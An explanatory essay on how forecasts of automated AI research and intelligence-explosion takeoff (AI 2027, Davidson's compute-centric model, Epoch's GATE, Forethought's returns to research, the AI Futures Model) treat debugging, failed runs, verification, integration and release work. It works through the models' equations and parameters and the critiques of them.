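# Do forecasts of automated AI research leave out debugging, failed runs, checking and release?

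## What do forecasts of automated AI research predict, and what might they leave out?

Companies that build AI systems now use them in AI research to write the code for experiments, run the experiments, read the results and suggest what to try next. Several groups have published numerical forecasts of how much faster AI will improve once it can do most or all of the researchers' work. One is the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI systems will probably become good enough at research during 2027 that a company would rather have them and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows the work down.

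The pace of automated AI research depends on which parts of the work AI speeds up. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task on its own with software tools, can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but finding out whether the idea behind it works may still take weeks. *Overhead costs* here means debugging, failed runs that have to be restarted, checking results (verification), making a change work alongside everyone else's (integration), and release work.

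A forecast that leaves out the weeks spent on debugging, failed runs, checking and release will predict too fast a *takeoff*, the period in which AI capabilities rise quickly because AI does AI research. But if the forecaster starts from a number measured on real research projects, that number will include this time, even if the model has no separate term for it.

### The life of one experiment

In an invented example, a researcher at an AI company suspects that a language model would learn more from the same text if the hardest passages came last in training.

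She has thirty ideas like this one and enough machines to test five. To pick the five, she needs *research taste*, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. AI systems already have some of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

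She picks the reordering idea, and an agent writes the code in ten minutes. Overnight she trains two small models on a few dozen chips, one with the new ordering and one without it. These runs use *experiment compute*, the computing power a company uses to test research ideas rather than to do final training runs or serve users. In the morning the two models are equally good, so the idea seems not to help.

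It isn't. The code sorted the passages correctly and then passed them to an older piece of software that shuffled them again, so the test compared the ordinary method with itself. Nothing crashed and no error message appeared. *Debugging*, which means finding and fixing faults like this one, takes her two days, and she only starts because she had expected at least some difference. Agents are uneven at this work. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

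The overnight test was a *failed run*, meaning that it used time and chips but gave no usable result. The repeat shows a small gain, so she orders a run twenty times larger, which also fails when a faulty machine stops it on the third day. Many other runs work as planned but show that an idea is no good, and these can take more effort than the failed runs. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied a contest in which people compete to make a training run faster. The Decoder reported that METR estimated roughly 16 hours of human work for each one per cent of speed gained, and found from interviews that most of the time went into ideas that did not work. METR stressed that the 16-hour figure is very uncertain.

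The larger run finishes, and the new ordering comes out 2 per cent ahead. The next step is *verification*, which means finding out whether a piece of code or an experimental result is correct and means what it seems to mean. The 2 per cent gain may be luck, so she repeats the comparison from different random starting points. She also checks that the hard passages don't resemble the test questions. Chan and colleagues suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that human work could shift towards verification as AI takes over the earlier steps.

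The result holds up, but a colleague has since changed the mix of text in the company's main training recipe. With both changes in place, half of the gain disappears, so more runs are needed. Making a change work alongside everyone else's in a larger codebase or training recipe is called *integration*. The company then trains its next large model, which can take three months or more. *Release work* follows, which means testing the finished model for abilities and dangers and getting it ready for use. The new ordering can't help anyone do further research until a trained model contains it.

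### What "faster" can mean

People use "faster" for several quantities that can differ widely. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a staff survey with an estimated productivity gain of about fourfold from its model Claude Mythos Preview. In the same document, it said the company's overall progress was well under twice as fast. These estimates can both be true because individual productivity and overall progress are different quantities. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety nonprofit, explained the differences in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

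*Serial labour acceleration* measures how much faster a company's staff would have to do everything, from coding to meetings, to be as productive without AI as they are with it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares a tenfold acceleration to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate. The measure includes debugging and checking by definition, so an AI that wrote code instantly but didn't speed up either would score low.

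*AI R&D uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up progress in AI software research, after accounting for limits such as compute. It is usually smaller than the speedup in the staff's own work, because the chips don't get faster too. If the researcher worked at four times her normal speed, she would find her bug in half a day but still wait all night for the small test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that progress depends on both compute and researchers, because researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work and have to come up with the experiments worth running.

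*Overall AI progress* is the rate at which model capabilities improve from better software and larger training runs combined. AI research staff speed up the software improvements. The larger training runs come mostly from buying more chips, which the company would have done anyway.

Greenblatt estimated that if Anthropic's staff worked four times faster, software research would go only about 2.15 times faster and overall AI progress about 1.75 times faster. The overall figure is lower because he credits software with two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs with the remaining third (two thirds of 2.15, plus one third). He did not believe staff were working four times faster, and his own low-confidence guess for serial labour acceleration at the time was 1.55 times.

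Seven months later, Cotra worked in the opposite direction. She started from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, and asked how much faster its staff must be working if AI caused the doubling. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check that estimate.

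| | Redwood Research: if staff worked four times faster | Cotra: if AI doubled overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | 4x | perhaps 10x |
| AI R&D uplift | about 2.15x | about 2–3x |
| Overall AI progress | about 1.75x | 2x |

Her labour figure is so high partly because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, and keeping up the new pace then takes more labour. She calls the figure very uncertain. Still, "ten times" and "twice" can both be accurate for the same company in the same month.

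Greenblatt separates all of these from *current work acceleration*, which is how much slower the company would have been if it had done last week's work without AI. This number tends to be high because people who have AI choose work that AI is good at. METR (2026) gives an example in a May note on how people reshuffle their tasks. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work and now finishes eight pull requests.

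Without AI, the new day's work would take twelve hours, so the speedup is 1.5. The old day's work now takes six hours, a speedup of 1.33. The engineer's real gain in value is between these two figures if the engineer divides the day sensibly. When AI cuts a pull request from five hours to one, the two speedups are further apart, at 3 and 1.67.

METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. These tasks raise the speedup on people's current work but add little to research. In a separate note from February, METR (2026) estimated time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times on tasks that seven of its own technical staff did with the coding agent Claude Code. METR treats this range as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

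### Why 90 per cent of the code is not ten times the speed

The share of code that AI writes is the hardest of these numbers to convert into a speedup. If having AI write 90 per cent of the code made a person ten times as fast, having it write 100 per cent would make them infinitely fast. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, as saying that AI generates "pretty much 100%" of the company's code.

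Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them writing 1,000 lines of code. AI then writes 900 of those lines, and she writes the other 100 in two hours. If the AI's 900 lines take none of her time, she finishes the week's work in 22 hours, about 1.8 times as fast. If she spends six hours telling the AI what to write and reading and correcting its code, the work takes 28 hours and the speedup is about 1.4.

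AI's share of the code can also rise without any speedup. She might write her 1,000 lines by hand as before while AI adds 9,000 lines of charts and viewing tools that she would otherwise have skipped. AI would then have written 90 per cent of the code, but her experiment would be no further along. Greenblatt gave this reason in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025) for guessing that a 90 per cent share meant less than a doubling of engineers' productivity. He also thought the share depended heavily on what one counts. He put it at around 50 per cent for merged code across Anthropic, and closer to 90 per cent when single-use scripts are included.

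The gains can still be large. The 1.8 in the example assumes the week's work stays the same, but a real researcher would use the freed hours for experiments that used to take too much work to code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, allowed for that. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, Kwa's simplest model gives 2.8 times the research output per person. He settled on about 2.5, far below the eightfold increase in code, and said the true figure could be lower, partly because some AI code may be wordy or barely useful.

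### Explicit, absorbed or absent

A forecasting model can treat each kind of overhead in one of three ways. The overhead is *explicit* if the model has a term for it. For example, in August 2026 the AI Futures Project added to its simulation the time a company needs to retrain an AI model with new algorithms, which it had previously left out. The simulated takeoff became somewhat slower.

A factor is *absorbed* if a forecast has no separate term for it but includes its effect in a number that the forecaster fitted to real research. METR's 16 hours per one per cent is such a number. It already includes the hours lost on ideas that fail, so anyone who uses it needs no extra allowance for them. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, applies the same reasoning to AI's weaknesses in judging evidence and in doing what people want. He argues that those weaknesses have already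 limited how much AI speeds up coders, so they should be "priced into the uplift trend" that the group extends into the future.

Work is *absent* from a model if the model has no term for it and no fitted number includes it. Halstead suspects that the model has such gaps, because real research has "many more steps and interacting stages". He allows for them by hand, giving each simulated takeoff a 25 per cent chance of having a minimum length of six months.

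A forecast can safely fold a task into its total only while that task keeps the same share of the work. Suppose, as an invented example, that verification takes 4 of METR's 16 hours, and that AI speeds up the other 12 hours tenfold but doesn't speed up verification. A forecaster who divides all 16 hours by ten would expect a one per cent gain every 1.6 hours. It would actually take 5.2 hours, and verification would grow from a quarter of the work to more than three quarters. Another tenfold speedup of the other work would only reduce the total to about 4.1 hours.

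If AI had also sped up verification tenfold, verification's share would have stayed at a quarter and the forecast would have been right. If AI had improved faster at verification than at the rest, progress would have been faster than forecast. Halstead qualifies his own argument in a similar way, saying that the trend may bend if research requires the lagging ability and that ability cannot grow as quickly as the others.

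Forecasters rely heavily on this condition because they extend their trends a long way. In the August update, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the group's forecasters, estimated that AI was speeding up coding about twofold and could replace a company's coders at a speedup of about twentyfold. At a twofold speedup, a chore that once took one hour in twenty is hard to notice. But if AI never sped up that chore, and the mix of work stayed the same, it alone would keep the overall speedup below twentyfold.

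## How did earlier forecasts divide AI research into tasks?

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the funder Open Philanthropy published in 2023, is a *decomposition model*, meaning a forecast that splits AI research into tasks or inputs, estimates how much AI speeds up each, and recombines them. It allows for tasks that hold back the rest because AI can't do them yet. Later forecasts by two research groups, Epoch AI and Forethought, hardly divided the work at all. The AI 2027 team, also writing later, listed the abilities that AI still lacked and estimated how long AI would take to gain each.

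### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how many years would pass between AI that could automate 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He measured progress in *effective compute*, the computing power in a training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that needs half as many calculations for the same result doubles effective compute. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20 per cent of them, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible.

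The simulation then calculates the size of the largest training run at each step by multiplying software quality, computing per dollar and dollars spent. That size determines the share of tasks that AI can do. AI takes over that share of the research on software and chips, so the largest training run grows faster. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, crossing the gap takes about 12 years if AI does none of the research and about 5 years if it helps. When he varied the inputs over 10,000 runs, the median was about 3 years.

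In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. His examples include writing code to perform a specified function and checking a maths proof. He breaks such tasks into their smallest subtasks and weights each by what people earned doing it in 2020. His model therefore counts checking as a task. It must count debugging too, since companies pay programmers for the days they spend on it. An AI that writes code but can't find the faults in it has automated only some of a programmer's subtasks.

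But the model has no separate term for either activity. It orders tasks only by how much effective compute an AI needs to do them. Someone who expects AI to learn checking last can represent that only by widening the whole gap.

The model does account for how the tasks left to people limit overall output. If AI automates half of the tasks in research, the people who did them move to the other half, which then gets twice the labour, so output at least doubles. AI can also do far more of its half than people did. How much that adds to output depends on how well extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others.

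Davidson represents this with a *CES function*, a formula that combines inputs into output with one constant *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. His best guess is that unlimited AI labour in the automated half would raise output at most another fourfold, to eight times the original level. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. At 90 per cent automation, that is between 10 and 1,000. Experiment compute is a separate input that neither people nor AI workers can replace, so a shortage of chips can lower these figures.

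The upper figure is optimistic for a company that has automated everything except checking. The company would reach it only if all its researchers switched to checking at once and a large volume of unchecked results made up for some of the missing checks. Davidson lists the instant reassignment of staff as a limitation of the model, and he describes his evidence on the strength of such bottlenecks as only weakly relevant.

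Davidson's forecast mostly accounts for failed runs and integration, because it estimates how much research improves software by fitting an equation to past spending. The equation implies that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brings about 1.25 doublings in software quality. That money paid for bad ideas, lost time and difficult merges as well as successes, so the 1.25 already reflects them. The number is still uncertain, because historical measurements of software progress disagree widely. Most give a doubling time of one to two years, and Davidson chose a cautious two and a half.

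Davidson acknowledges that the simulation leaves out release work. To allow for it, he generally forecast a takeoff about 30 per cent longer than the model's. The extra time also covers delays in moving staff between jobs and what he calls "unmodelled schlep", such as gathering data. It includes ordinary testing before release but not an unusually long delay for safety. He didn't expect large lags within AI research itself, because tools for a company's own researchers face fewer regulations and no distrustful customers.

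Thirty per cent of a three-to-five-year takeoff is about one to one and a half years. Errors in the other inputs mattered more for the date at which AI can do everything. The AI Futures Project reported in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that computing and algorithms had both advanced faster than Davidson expected. Davidson's model originally gave a date of around 2040, but with the newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

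### GATE and the price of progress

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the whole world economy. AI takes over jobs, the economy grows, and some of the extra output goes into chips and research, which make AI better. Epoch borrowed Davidson's idea of a gap in effective compute, but its tasks are those of the entire labour market. The AI Futures Project describes both models as splitting AI research into many tasks. That is true of Davidson's model but not of GATE, in which software research is a single sum of money:

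*growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ*

S is the efficiency of AI software relative to the start of 2025, and I is yearly spending on software research. With Epoch's central value of 0.14 for λ, ten times the spending makes software improve only about 38 per cent faster. The value of 0.32 for φ means that each doubling of efficiency slows later growth by about a fifth, because the easier improvements have already been made.

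The constant θ reflects almost all the overhead. Epoch set it so that 2025 spending of about $5 billion produces the software growth it estimated for that time, about 70 per cent a year. If researchers had had no bugs or failed runs, the same $5 billion would have produced more growth and θ would be larger. The $5 billion covers only wages, for an assumed 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, so it leaves out the cost of the chips used in failed runs, but θ still reflects the effect of those runs on the pace of research.

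θ stays fixed even if AI speeds up coding much more than checking. GATE can't show the difference because it tracks spending, not the work that spending pays for. GATE's set of labour tasks is also fixed, so automation can't create new kinds of work, which Epoch lists as a limitation.

GATE also has no separate training runs. It adds computing power to the largest run continuously, which leaves out the time spent waiting for a run to finish, testing the model and releasing it. Epoch justifies this by saying that the newest computing power makes up most of the total when budgets grow exponentially, and that companies already train in many overlapping stages. The simplification does little harm in a forecast that covers decades, but if several years of progress took only a few months, a single three-month training run would take up much of that time.

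### AI 2027: a list of missing abilities

The AI 2027 team forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive and the takeoff that would follow. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define a superhuman coder as an AI system that a company could use to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing power, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include setting up experiments but not deciding which to run.

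They used two methods to estimate when it would arrive. One extends the trend in the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Lifland put more weight on the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks that people attempted for up to eight hours each. The forecasters estimated when AI would reach about the best human level on these tasks. They then listed what RE-Bench leaves out and estimated how many months each missing ability would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

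| What AI must also handle (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No supplied tests and only a vague goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects inside an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
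| Working far faster and more cheaply | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Large codebases and interdependent projects are integration problems, and an AI without supplied tests has to verify its own work. The medians for these three rows add up to about 10 months for Lifland, 7 for Jurkovic and 31 for FutureSearch. That is roughly a quarter of the total for Lifland, a little less for Jurkovic and two fifths for FutureSearch. The calendar delays are shorter because AI speeds up research as the gaps close.

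Forecasters disagree most about how well AI can work when nobody supplies a test. On RE-Bench, AI agents ran the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts ran it 3.4 times. An agent that succeeds by trying many things and keeping whatever scores best will do worse when there is no score. Jurkovic compared tidy and messy tasks and found that, on those longer than an hour, AI's best result on the messier tasks was about seven months behind its best on the tidier ones. Lifland expected skill at long projects to carry over to vague ones, but wrote that progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly brought less practical benefit than he expected.

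The table has no row for debugging, but FutureSearch raised it when explaining its estimate of 11 months for large codebases. It said a fix might change more than 10,000 lines, and it was unsure how much harder it is for AI to find and fix bugs in a large project than to write such a project. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, an essay on the FutureSearch forecast, adds the problem of dividing one project among many agents and combining their work. FutureSearch's median date from this method was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

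These months measure how long it takes AI to become able to do the work, not how long the work takes. The superhuman coder, by definition, merges and tests code at 30 times human speed, but a check that needs a second training run would still take as long as the chips take to run it. The forecast explicitly counts integration and some verification as delays before the milestone, but has no term for the time they take afterwards.

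Another estimate may include some of the time spent on failed runs and checking. AI 2027 calls AI R&D uplift the *progress multiplier*. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to give a multiplier of 8.5, and Jurkovic expected 5.5. Both figures are far below 30, so the forecasters clearly thought that other things would hold research back. They didn't say how much of the difference came from failed runs or checking.

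Accounting for release makes this model's forecast earlier. The trends come from public AI models, but a company can use a new model in its own research before the public gets it, so Lifland and Jurkovic subtracted a little over a month.

### From human-only years to months

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long the existing human staff would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, then divides this *human-only time* by the progress multiplier. The human-only time is 19 years for the step from an AI that matches the best human researchers to one that is vastly better. The multiplier is 25 at the start of this step and 250 at the end. At a constant 25, the 19 years of research would take nine months. If the multiplier rises smoothly to 250, they would take between three and four months. The forecast's median dates for the two milestones, July and November 2027,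 are four months apart.

The forecasters estimated that human researchers alone would need 95 years for the next step, to superintelligence, with an 80 per cent range from 2.4 years to a million years. Such estimates should include the time researchers would spend on bugs, failed runs and checks. But no one fitted these estimates to past projects, so they include that time only to the extent that the forecasters had it in mind.

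Dividing the whole period by one multiplier also assumes that AI shortens its parts by that factor on average. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 95 years is spent waiting for training runs that no AI can shorten. That wait alone would last more than 11 months, but the forecast's median dates leave only five months for the entire step.

AI 2027 also left out experiment compute. The AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that the forecast had modelled only labour as an input to software progress, and that later adding experiment compute moved its superhuman coder date back by about a year. This describes the original version best, because Lifland had already changed the timeline model in May 2025 to combine labour with compute and to better account for diminishing returns. This and smaller changes moved his median under "benchmarks and gaps" from December 2028 to March 2030.

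In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one critic argued against the forecast using Amdahl's law, the computing rule that the part of a job left at its old speed limits the speedup of the whole. In the discussion of the piece, the critic granted that the argument mostly rested on a misreading of the milestones. A superhuman coder must beat the best engineers at every coding task, including any that would otherwise slow the others down. The critic also suggested that the forecasts list the activities each milestone includes. Such a list would help because the definition of a superhuman coder mentions setting up experiments but not debugging or checking results.

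The concession resolves the objection that AI 2027 left slow coding work out of its milestones. It doesn't settle how long AI will take to reach them, and the critic still wanted to revisit the estimates of how long humans would take without AI. It also doesn't address delays caused by chips, since being better at every coding task doesn't make a given training run finish sooner.

*Comments on AI 2027* raises a different objection to the list of gaps, which is that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. One respondent partly agreed, noting that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master chess, but added that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from real work. The table's last row shows how much time the forecasters allowed for this problem. FutureSearch allowed 14.7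 months, nearly five times Jurkovic's 3.

### Forethought's single number

Forethought, where Davidson now works, models a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. The main question is whether research gets harder faster than the AI workforce grows. To answer it, Forethought uses the *returns to research effort*, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Davidson's 2023 figure of 1.25 is an early estimate of r.

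Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice the effort, and with twice as many researchers it takes just as long. If r is 2, it takes only 1.41 times the effort and 71 per cent as long. If r is a half, it takes four times the effort and twice as long. Progress therefore speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

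Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues' paper on an intelligence explosion. By the arithmetic above, each doubling would take 89 to 72 per cent as long as the previous one. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress. They stress that the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models.

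Because r is measured from total research effort, it already reflects failed experiments, and lowering it to allow for them would count them twice. Suppose a field's total research effort grows fourfold while its software becomes eight times as efficient. Effort has doubled twice and efficiency three times, so r is 1.5. If half of the effort went into bugs and dead ends throughout, the useful half also grew fourfold, and r is still 1.5.

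The same is true if the wasted share of all effort to date was rising. If it had risen from a half to three quarters, useful effort would only have doubled, and the return on useful effort alone would be 3. The measured r would still be 1.5, because the extra waste had already lowered it. The measured r therefore already includes the effects of debugging, failed runs, verification and integration, provided that people counted the hours spent on them as research effort and that AI changes those hours in the same proportion as other research hours.

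AI 2027's takeoff model also used an r, but its value isn't based on such a history. The team worked backwards to it from their own estimate of how long humans alone would take to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best researchers. Any overhead they overlooked in that estimate would also be missing from their r.

Forethought's r doesn't account for a delay that human researchers never faced, and estimating r from real data wouldn't fix this. They could use a better algorithm in their next experiment without first becoming better researchers themselves. An AI workforce immediately speeds up somewhat if an improvement lets the current model run on less compute. But if the improvement is in how models learn, the company has to train a model with it before its AI researchers become more capable. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, list long training runs as a separate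 obstacle and say there is no direct evidence on how much these runs would slow progress. Companies might avoid some of the delay by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training.

Experiment compute causes a similar problem, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It isn't clear that experiments have to grow this way, since researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs.

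The AI Futures Project has its own objections to Forethought's model, which Davidson wrote with Houlden. The model can't account for growth in a company's supply of chips, and its authors adjusted r by hand for several effects that a larger model would calculate. It also expresses every improvement as a gain in the number of parallel workers. The AI Futures Project would rather measure research taste, because it expects better choices of experiment to drive most of any intelligence explosion.

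A better estimate of r would need figures that AI companies hold. Chan and colleagues ask for data on how the companies divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research.

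## How does the AI Futures Model account for debugging, experiments and checking?

The AI Futures Model, a simulation the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, has separate terms for coding, experiments and skill at choosing experiments, whereas Forethought's r reduces all of research to one number. Thomas Kwa of METR counted 33 parameters in the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the forecasters had data for only some of these and set the rest by intuition.

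The simulated company passes several milestones, and the same equations apply throughout. An *Automated Coder* can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff while using 5 per cent of the project's computing power. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* also has the research taste of the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers. Superintelligence comes later and is far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

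### From coding tasks to software progress

The calculation starts with a range of coding tasks, from easy to hard. AI contributes nothing to a task until effective compute reaches the level that the task requires. After that, it becomes steadily more efficient at the task. The model adds AI labour to human labour:

*labour on one task = human labour + AI efficiency × computing power given to AI coders*

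A CES function then combines all the tasks into total coding labour. Its exponent, ρ, is −2, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − ρ), or one third, so extra work on one task does little to make up for missing work on another. If AI can do unlimited amounts of half the tasks and the human coders all move to the other half, coding labour rises by a factor of 2.8, compared with up to eight under Davidson's best guess. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, it rises by a factor of about 32, compared with up to 1,000.

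Adding coders helps less than speeding up the ones a company already has, so the model raises coding labour to a power of about 0.5, roughly its square root. A hundred times as much coding labour therefore counts as about a tenfold speedup.

The next step is *experiment throughput*, the rate at which a research organisation completes experiments, given its labour and experiment compute. The model discounts compute too, by raising it to the power 0.65, so ten times the chips count as about 4.5 times. A CES function then combines the two discounted inputs:

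*throughput = (a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

For labour and chips, the median estimate of ρ is −0.155, which is an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. They can therefore replace each other much more easily than coding tasks can, although a company still needs both.

Suppose, for illustration, that coding labour and compute have equal weights (a = 0.5) and both start at 1. Coding labour then increases tenfold while compute stays the same. The square root of 10 is 3.16, and raising that to the power −0.155 gives 0.837. The compute term is still 1, so the average of the two is 0.918. Raising this to the power 1/ρ, or about −6.45, gives 1.73, so ten times the coding labour produces about 1.7 times as many experiments.

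With the same weights, ten times as many chips and no extra labour would double throughput, and ten times as much of both would multiply it by about 3.7. The company whose AI does 90 per cent of its coding tasks would have 32 times as much coding labour but would run only 2.2 times as many experiments.

Throughput would keep rising slowly if the company kept adding coding labour, up to a ceiling of about 87 times. That ceiling depends heavily on the weights. The forecasters' 90 per cent range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times. This one estimate has to account for most of what happens in an experiment besides coding, and the forecasters know very little about it.

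The model multiplies throughput by research taste. In the December version, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a median researcher. AI replaces the people whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average taste of whoever is left. If AI doubled that average in the example above, 1.7 times as many experiments would amount to about 3.5 times the research effort.

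Research effort then improves software:

*growth rate of software efficiency = research effort × S^(−β)*

S is software efficiency, and β measures how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. Better software and larger training runs both raise effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding tasks and improves its taste.

Once AI does all the research, improvements in taste could speed up progress without more chips. This happens in the model if each doubling of effective compute improves taste by more than β doublings. It happened in 38 per cent of the simulations with Lifland's parameters. In his median case, each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the last if only taste were improving. Growth in the supply of chips would shorten the doubling times.

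### Where the overhead costs go

The December model has separate terms for experiment compute and research taste, but not for the other work needed to turn an idea into a result, such as debugging and checking. Most of that work is still included in a broader term or a fitted number.

| Overhead cost | Where it falls in the December 2025 model | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging code | Coding labour | Absorbed |
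| Reviewing AI's code | Estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today | Absorbed at today's level |
| Merging changes | Coding labour and the discount for parallel work | Absorbed |
| Failed runs | Experiment compute and the 2024 rate of software progress | Absorbed |
| Checking results | Research taste, and experiment compute for repeat runs | Mostly absorbed |
| Waiting for a run to finish | 2024 rate of software progress | Absorbed at 2024 speeds |
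| Training a new model to use better algorithms | Nowhere until August 2026 | Absent, then explicit |
| Testing before release | Nowhere | Absent |

Debugging can reasonably count as coding. A company that still needed people to debug AI's code could not dismiss its coding staff, so it would not yet have an Automated Coder. If debugging is the last coding task AI learns, it belongs at the hard end of the range of tasks. Because the tasks substitute poorly for each other, debugging would limit coding labour until AI could do it.

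It is difficult to know how far away the hard end is. In December the forecasters estimated this using METR's time horizon. They extended the trend in the length of coding task that AI could complete, then guessed what length would correspond to an Automated Coder. Lifland guessed about 130 years of skilled human work. In the discussion below the announcement, Kwa called even three years "complete overkill" for the point at which experiments and research taste become the main constraint. Another commenter defended very long horizons as an allowance for tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that real projects require. On that reading, Lifland's 130 years includes a guessed allowance for much of the difficulty of working in a large, messy codebase.

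The model accounts for reviewing less well. The equation for a single task adds AI's labour to people's and leaves out the work of explaining the task to an agent, reading what it wrote and sending it back. One of the model's builders wrote in the same discussion that a more detailed model of delegating and reviewing would be more accurate, but the team hadn't worked one out in time.

However, the forecasters fit the share of tasks that AI can do to their estimate of today's *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Time spent reviewing AI-written code lowers the uplift and therefore the fitted share, so the simulation starts with today's reviewing accounted for. It becomes inaccurate if reviewing takes up a growing part of engineers' time as agents write more code.

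For experiments, the AI Futures Model is fitted to the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024, which already reflects crashed runs, dead ends and repeated tests. The simulation would overestimate the speed of progress if AI agents launched more careless runs than people did in 2024, and underestimate it if they caught more faults before using the chips.

The model's taste term covers part of checking results. An AI that misreads its experiments has poor taste, which lowers the value of every experiment it runs. Repeat runs use up experiment compute. But the model has no separate term for the hours spent analysing a result or for the time a run takes.

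Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, wanted to think more about these "serial speed bottlenecks", steps that have to happen one after another. The model is built on the expectation that experiment compute will be the constraint instead. Suppose a project needs four three-week experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. With a hundred times the chips and equal weights, simulated throughput rises about 3.8 times, but the project still takes twelve weeks unless the company can shorten each run by spreading it over more chips.

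The discount for parallel work is the closest the model comes to accounting for integration, because it covers the effort of coordinating. But the model applies the same discount to people and AI. Kwa suggested that AI researchers might coordinate better than people, and one of the forecasters agreed that the discounts should ideally differ.

To allow for what the model leaves out, Lifland moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. But he put the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years at 60 per cent, higher than the model's 43 per cent. He expected the unknown mistakes to make the real takeoff slower than the simulated one, but he thought other omissions mattered more. AI could speed up the design and production of chips, and a company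 with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs less compute.

### Why the forecast moved later than AI 2027's

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model put a superhuman coder, the milestone that AI 2027 used, in December 2031. The part of the AI 2027 forecast that extended the time-horizon trend had given January 2027 or September 2028, depending on whether the trend itself sped up. The new date is therefore about three to five years later. The forecasters broke down the five-year difference:

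| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less effect from AI's help with research before the milestone | about 2 years |
| Experiment compute as an input to software progress | about 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in the company's chips and staff | about 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |

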